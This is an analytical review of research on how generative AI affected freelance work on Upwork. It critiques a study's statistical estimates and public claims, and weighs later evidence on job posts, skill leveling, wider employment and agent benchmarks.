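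Even so, 2 percent is probably too low. When a freelancer goes from one job in a month to none, asinh falls by 0.88, so an average fall of 0.020 corresponds to about 0.023 fewer jobs per freelancer each month. That is about 6.5 percent of the average of 0.35 jobs. The loss would be larger if some freelancers went from two jobs to one, because that lowers asinh by less. Writers' own average may also have differed from the whole sample's.

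The Poisson estimate for image generators was −0.053, with a standard error of 0.314, which is too imprecise to be informative. The study does not report a Poisson estimate for earnings, so there is no version of its most widely quoted result that avoids the problem of units.

The authors applied the 5.2 percent fall to Upwork's 2023 revenue of $689 million and estimated that the company could lose about $34 million a year if AI became able to do every kind of job on the platform. But Upwork's revenue depends on total dollars, and 5.2 percent is not an estimate of the fall in that total, so the true figure could be well above or below $34 million.

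### Whether better freelancers were protected

Reshef's Yelp study found that good restaurants withstood new competition better than weak ones. Hui and colleagues cite it as one reason to expect that AI would mainly hurt weaker freelancers. They tested this using six measures of quality: the number of past jobs, past income on Upwork, the skill level that clients had asked for, success rate, hourly rate and whether the freelancer had a "Top Rated" badge.

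None of the six offered statistically significant protection from either kind of AI, and several were associated with larger losses. After ChatGPT, jobs fell by 1.7 percent for writers without a badge and 4.1 percent for those with one. Earnings fell by 5.4 percent for writers without a badge and 14.1 percent for those with one. For image workers, the badge made no significant difference.

Hui and colleagues misread one of these results. They write in their October 2024 manuscript that a 1 percent increase in a writer's past earnings led to a further 0.5 percent fall in jobs and a further 1.7 percent fall in income, but both numbers are about a hundred times too large. Hui repeated them in *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

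The coefficient for jobs is −0.005, and it multiplies the inverse hyperbolic sine of past earnings. A 1 percent increase in past earnings raises that by only about 0.01, so the further change in jobs is

−0.005 × 0.01 = −0.00005, or −0.005 percent

Doubling past earnings raises it by ln(2), or 0.69, which gives a further fall of about 0.35 percent. The same calculation works for income, where the coefficient is −0.017:

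| Increase in past earnings | Further fall in jobs | Further fall in income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.017% |
| Doubling | 0.35% | 1.2% |
| Tenfold | 1.2% | 3.9% |

The published interpretation implies implausibly large losses. If each 1 percent increase in past earnings cut income by a further 1.7 percent, a writer with twice another's past earnings would lose an extra 70 percent, because doubling takes about 70 such increases. That doesn't fit an average loss of around 5 percent. The early version by Hui and colleagues is easier to interpret because it splits writers at the median. Those with above-median past earnings lost a further 1.2 percent of their jobs, a difference that was only marginally significant.

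The many months without work also complicate the claim that top freelancers suffered most. Suppose one writer gets one job in each of 40 months out of 100, another does so in only 10, and AI takes away a tenth of each writer's jobs. The busier writer loses four jobs and the other loses one, so the busier writer's average falls four times as far on the asinh scale, even though the percentage loss is the same. Successful freelancers tend to be busier, so the asinh formula may account for some of their apparently larger losses. The finding that quality gave no protection is better supported than the finding that the best freelancers did worst. In their published abstract, Hui and colleagues call the evidence for the second finding "suggestive".

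If top freelancers did lose more, it may be because they do the kinds of work that AI replaces most easily. They also charge more and did not significantly cut their prices after the tools came out, so clients had more to save by switching. Speaking to WashU Olin Business School, Reshef favored a third explanation, that stronger workers lose their "competitive edge" because AI helps weaker ones most, as experiments had found. Hui and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they did not observe who used AI.

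### What the data leave out

The researchers saw each profile only once, in April 2023, so the data exclude anyone who had closed an account by then. If ChatGPT drove some writers off Upwork altogether, the study omits the people hurt most and understates the damage. The researchers also could not see whether freelancers had changed their profiles, so a writer who had switched to another occupation by April could appear in the comparison group.

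Hui and colleagues also could not see work outside Upwork. A writer who lost jobs there may have found others elsewhere, in which case their total earnings fell by less than their Upwork earnings. The paper cites earlier research by Horton, which found that few freelancers use several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are not close substitutes. These findings make it less likely that freelancers replaced all the work they lost, but they don't measure how much work freelancers found elsewhere.

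The authors consider their ChatGPT estimate a lower bound because the tool probably reduced work in the comparison occupations too. If it instead created work in those occupations, such as programming, the gap between them and writers would overstate what writers lost.

The study's most serious limitation is that, as the authors acknowledge, it cannot separate the effects of demand from those of supply. This affects its main conclusion, stated in the abstract, that generative AI may "reduce overall demand for workers". Clients may have posted fewer writing jobs because ChatGPT could do them. Or ChatGPT may have enabled more people to offer writing services, or let some freelancers take on more jobs, leaving less work for the others. An established writer would lose income either way, but clients would be buying less human work only in the first case. Distinguishing the two requires data on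 how many jobs clients posted and how many people applied for each.

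## Public statements on AI and jobs, and later evidence

Reshef's team has presented the freelancer study to a wider public at least twice. VoxEU, a site where economists summarize research for policymakers, published a column between October 2023 and May 2024, before the journal article came out. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a longer piece after the journal article. That piece cites research from 2025. In both, the writers use "we" and call the study their own, so the views are not Reshef's alone.

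### What the team has argued

In the Brookings article, Reshef's team suggests that generative AI is "leveling the playing field" among freelancers. With ChatGPT or DALL-E 2, a beginner can produce work close to what only the best freelancers used to deliver, so clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. Earlier technologies tended to help skilled workers most, but the team expects that AI may narrow differences in earnings.

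In the VoxEU column, they also "speculate" that AI could replace even more labor in the long run, and they argue that employers are better placed than workers to profit from it. In the Brookings article, they "conjecture" that the declines in employment and earnings will persist and may accelerate, affecting more occupations.

The team considers freelancers especially vulnerable because most lack an employer's retirement plan and unemployment insurance, and because they have faced legal challenges when they tried to form unions. The team therefore wants policymakers to pay for retraining, update labor protections and the social safety net, and widen access to AI tools. It also wants better tracking of AI's effects through federal labor data. The proposals don't include costs or program designs, and the Upwork study did not test any of them.

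The team is more hopeful about the long run. Past technologies displaced workers at first but later created new kinds of work. Cheaper services in one field can also bring business to another, as machine translation did for small exporters on eBay. The team argues that such gains depend on investment in training and on companies redesigning work around people and AI together.

### Where the articles go further than the paper

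The Brookings article reports as a finding that AI hurt skilled freelancers more. In the paper, Hui, Reshef and Zhou call the evidence for this "suggestive" and note that the differences were often not statistically significant, especially for income. The VoxEU wording, "if anything", is closer to the paper.

The leveling argument is also only one of the paper's explanations. If it is right, the gap between strong and weak freelancers narrowed because the strong ones lost more. Writers without a "Top Rated" badge lost work too, so weaker freelancers were no better off.

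The study provides little basis for the forecast. In the Brookings article, the team describes the data as covering the first six to eight months after the tools came out, but the ChatGPT data end in April 2023, within five months of its release. A gap that widens for five months could keep widening for years, or it could level off once most interested clients have tried the tool. In the paper, the authors say the effects "could grow", but they also list possible offsets, such as freelancers learning new skills or changing occupation.

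### Did clients post fewer jobs?

The Upwork study could not show whether clients wanted less human work or whether more freelancers were competing for it. Researchers with data on job posts have since found evidence of both.

Demirci and two coauthors studied 1.4 million posts on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, posts for work that AI could easily automate fell by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators came out, according to the summary of the same study in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

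Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, had data on bids as well as posts, from September 2021 to August 2023. They sorted the jobs into submarkets and used difference-in-differences to compare those more and less exposed to ChatGPT. In the more exposed submarkets, clients posted fewer jobs and freelancers made fewer bids. Bids fell by less than jobs did, so each job attracted more competitors. Hui and colleagues cite an average fall of 3.87 percent from an early version of this study.

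Liu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT helped people move into programming, where the average job paid $345, compared with $239 elsewhere. Freelancers with better ratings and higher earnings per bid were more likely to switch, and those who switched benefited financially. But demand for programming was falling, so the newcomers increased competition for jobs.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided job posts into 116 skill groups and used an AI model to classify each group as replaceable by ChatGPT, complementary to it, or unaffected. After ChatGPT's release, demand grew only for complementary and unaffected skills. *AI and jobs*, a review of the wider research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the fall in demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation at 20 to 50 percent. The two papers are not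 fully independent, because del Rio-Chanona and Teutloff worked on both.

Like Hui and colleagues, all of these studies find a negative effect on writing jobs, but most of the falls in job posts are much larger than the 2 percent fall in jobs per freelancer. Part of the reason is the inverse hyperbolic sine formula, which probably made the Upwork figure too small. Jobs per freelancer also falls less than the total number of jobs when some freelancers leave. Suppose 100 writers share 100 jobs a month and the number of jobs falls by 21 percent. If 10 writers close their accounts, the other 90 share 79 jobs, or 0.88 each. A researcher who sees only those 90 writers will find a loss of 12 percent instead of 21 percent.

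### Have the losses grown?

The best test of the team's forecast is Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), which followed 49,610 freelancers on the same platform, Upwork, from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data end almost three years later than those of Hui and colleagues. Siddiq and Zhang scored each type of work by its exposure to AI, rather than comparing writers with everyone else. They estimated how much more the number of contracts fell in translation, the most exposed category, than in work with no exposure. They also tested whether clients still favored freelancers with strong profiles and high prices.

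| Most exposed work compared with unexposed work | All quarters after ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of freelancers with high prices | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

The first row implies a fall of about 6 percent over the first two and a half years, followed by 9.6 percent in the latest year. The team was therefore right that the losses would last and grow, but two averages can't show whether the decline got faster from year to year.

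Like those in the original study, these percentages are approximate, because Siddiq and Zhang used the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts and more than half of the quarterly observations are zero. Their study also leaves out people who had closed their accounts, as the original did, so the true losses may be larger. On the other hand, the table describes an extreme comparison. For the average freelancer, whose exposure is about a third of the maximum, the same estimate implies a fall of only about 2 percent.

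Upwork's own figures show that AI's effect on freelance work now depends heavily on the type of work. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Three of the authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and three work at Upwork. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates freelance work, so the paper's evidence of decline is especially credible.

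That evidence is strongest for writing. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. Its share of posts then dropped by almost a third in a single year:

| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
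| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Writers and image workers had almost identical losses in the original study, but writing has fared much worse than design in these later figures. A field's share can rise while its number of posts falls, so the table shows which fields did better than others but not which ones grew.

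In 43 of 63 types of work, share fell if people often use ChatGPT for that work and rose if they do not. The other 20 did not follow this pattern, so direct replacement by ChatGPT explains only part of the change.

Chin and colleagues also offer some support for the team's long-run hopes. AI-related projects include jobs that require AI skills or tools and jobs that involve improving AI output. Their fixed budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other projects of the same type posted in the same month. Their posted hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. AI-related projects therefore seem to be larger rather than better paid per hour. The paper also doesn't show whether the writers who lost work are the people who get these projects.

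### Has the gap between strong and weak freelancers narrowed?

Siddiq and Zhang's results support the leveling argument. They used each freelancer's profile to predict how many contracts that person would get, then measured how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT came out, clients' choices in exposed fields depended less on experience, credentials and reputation, and slightly more on price. Clients also moved toward cheaper freelancers, particularly in the latest year. Siddiq and Zhang call this "commoditization", meaning that clients increasingly treat workers as interchangeable.

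Their evidence on strong profiles is less decisive than it looks. They identified strong profiles partly by how well they predicted contracts before ChatGPT, so the strong group consists largely of busy freelancers. Losses among busy freelancers can look larger on a logarithmic scale, as in the original study. The shift toward cheaper freelancers is better evidence, because price was only weakly related to profile strength.

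Teutloff and colleagues found more demand for skilled freelancers and less for novices in fields where AI complements human work, such as machine learning, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. Liu and colleagues found that skilled freelancers were the most likely to move into programming. These results are compatible with the Upwork study, which included only freelancers who worked in a single occupation. A top copyeditor may lose more than a weak one by staying in copyediting, but may also find it easier to move to another occupation.

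In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' review, AI helped novices most with simple tasks, while the results for complex tasks were mixed. Over 70 percent of the experiments tested simple tasks, so they are stronger evidence of leveling in short, well-defined tasks than in work generally.

### Ordinary employment

The team's suggestion that losses may spread across occupations is much harder to confirm outside freelancing. The most prominent evidence for it comes from Brynjolfsson, who worked with Hui on the eBay study, and his coauthors Chandar and Chen. Using payroll records, they found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) describe this result and dispute it. Employment among these young workers fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment among older workers in the same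 occupations held steady or grew, according to the passage quoted in Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*.

Iscenko and Millet doubt that AI was the cause, because job vacancies peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Early-career employment has also fallen in Denmark, but *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that AI adoption was not the main reason. In the United States, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to Stanford's SIEPR. A later Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, calls the evidence inconclusive.

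Job losses among young people might not show up in unemployment rates for broad groups, so the American results do not directly contradict each other. Hui and colleagues also expected ordinary jobs to differ from freelancing, because an ordinary job combines many tasks.

The payroll study conflicts with the leveling argument because the least experienced workers lost the most. The way companies organize work may explain the conflict. Senior employees often supervise others and deal with clients, while an experienced freelancer may do the same task as a beginner at a higher price.

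### Would the proposals help?

Retraining may not be enough unless freelancers can prove what they have learned. In *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20. Many used AI to plan their learning, but they found its advice generic and had to spend time checking it. They also struggled to show clients their new skills. Certificates could help with this, but they may help less if clients are paying less attention to credentials, as Siddiq and Zhang found.

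Wider access to AI tools has a similar weakness, because clients have access too. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, uses the term "adoption bind" for freelancers' reliance on the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. A freelancer without AI may be at a disadvantage, but giving it to everyone would not bring back the jobs that clients no longer post.

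Freelancers without unemployment insurance are exposed to any sudden loss of work, whatever the cause, so the case for better protections does not depend on the exact size of AI's effect. None of these studies examines whether particular benefits would help or who should pay for them.

### How far the technology has moved

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, can now do far more freelance work than the tools in the Upwork study could. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

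The 41 percent figure does not measure how much work freelancers have lost. When an agent succeeds on four projects in ten, the client still has to find out which ones failed. Some clients will pay a person to check the result or take responsibility for it. Others may order more work because it costs less. Chin and colleagues also argue that technical ability alone does not determine what happens to jobs.

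Freelancers can also lose work long before AI does well on such a test, because a client who wants a paragraph edited doesn't need a system that can complete a whole project. Writers were already getting fewer jobs in early 2023, more than two years before the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

The index alone is therefore not enough to judge the team's forecast. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026 and Chin and colleagues' in June, so neither study covers the period since Claude Fable 5.2 came out.
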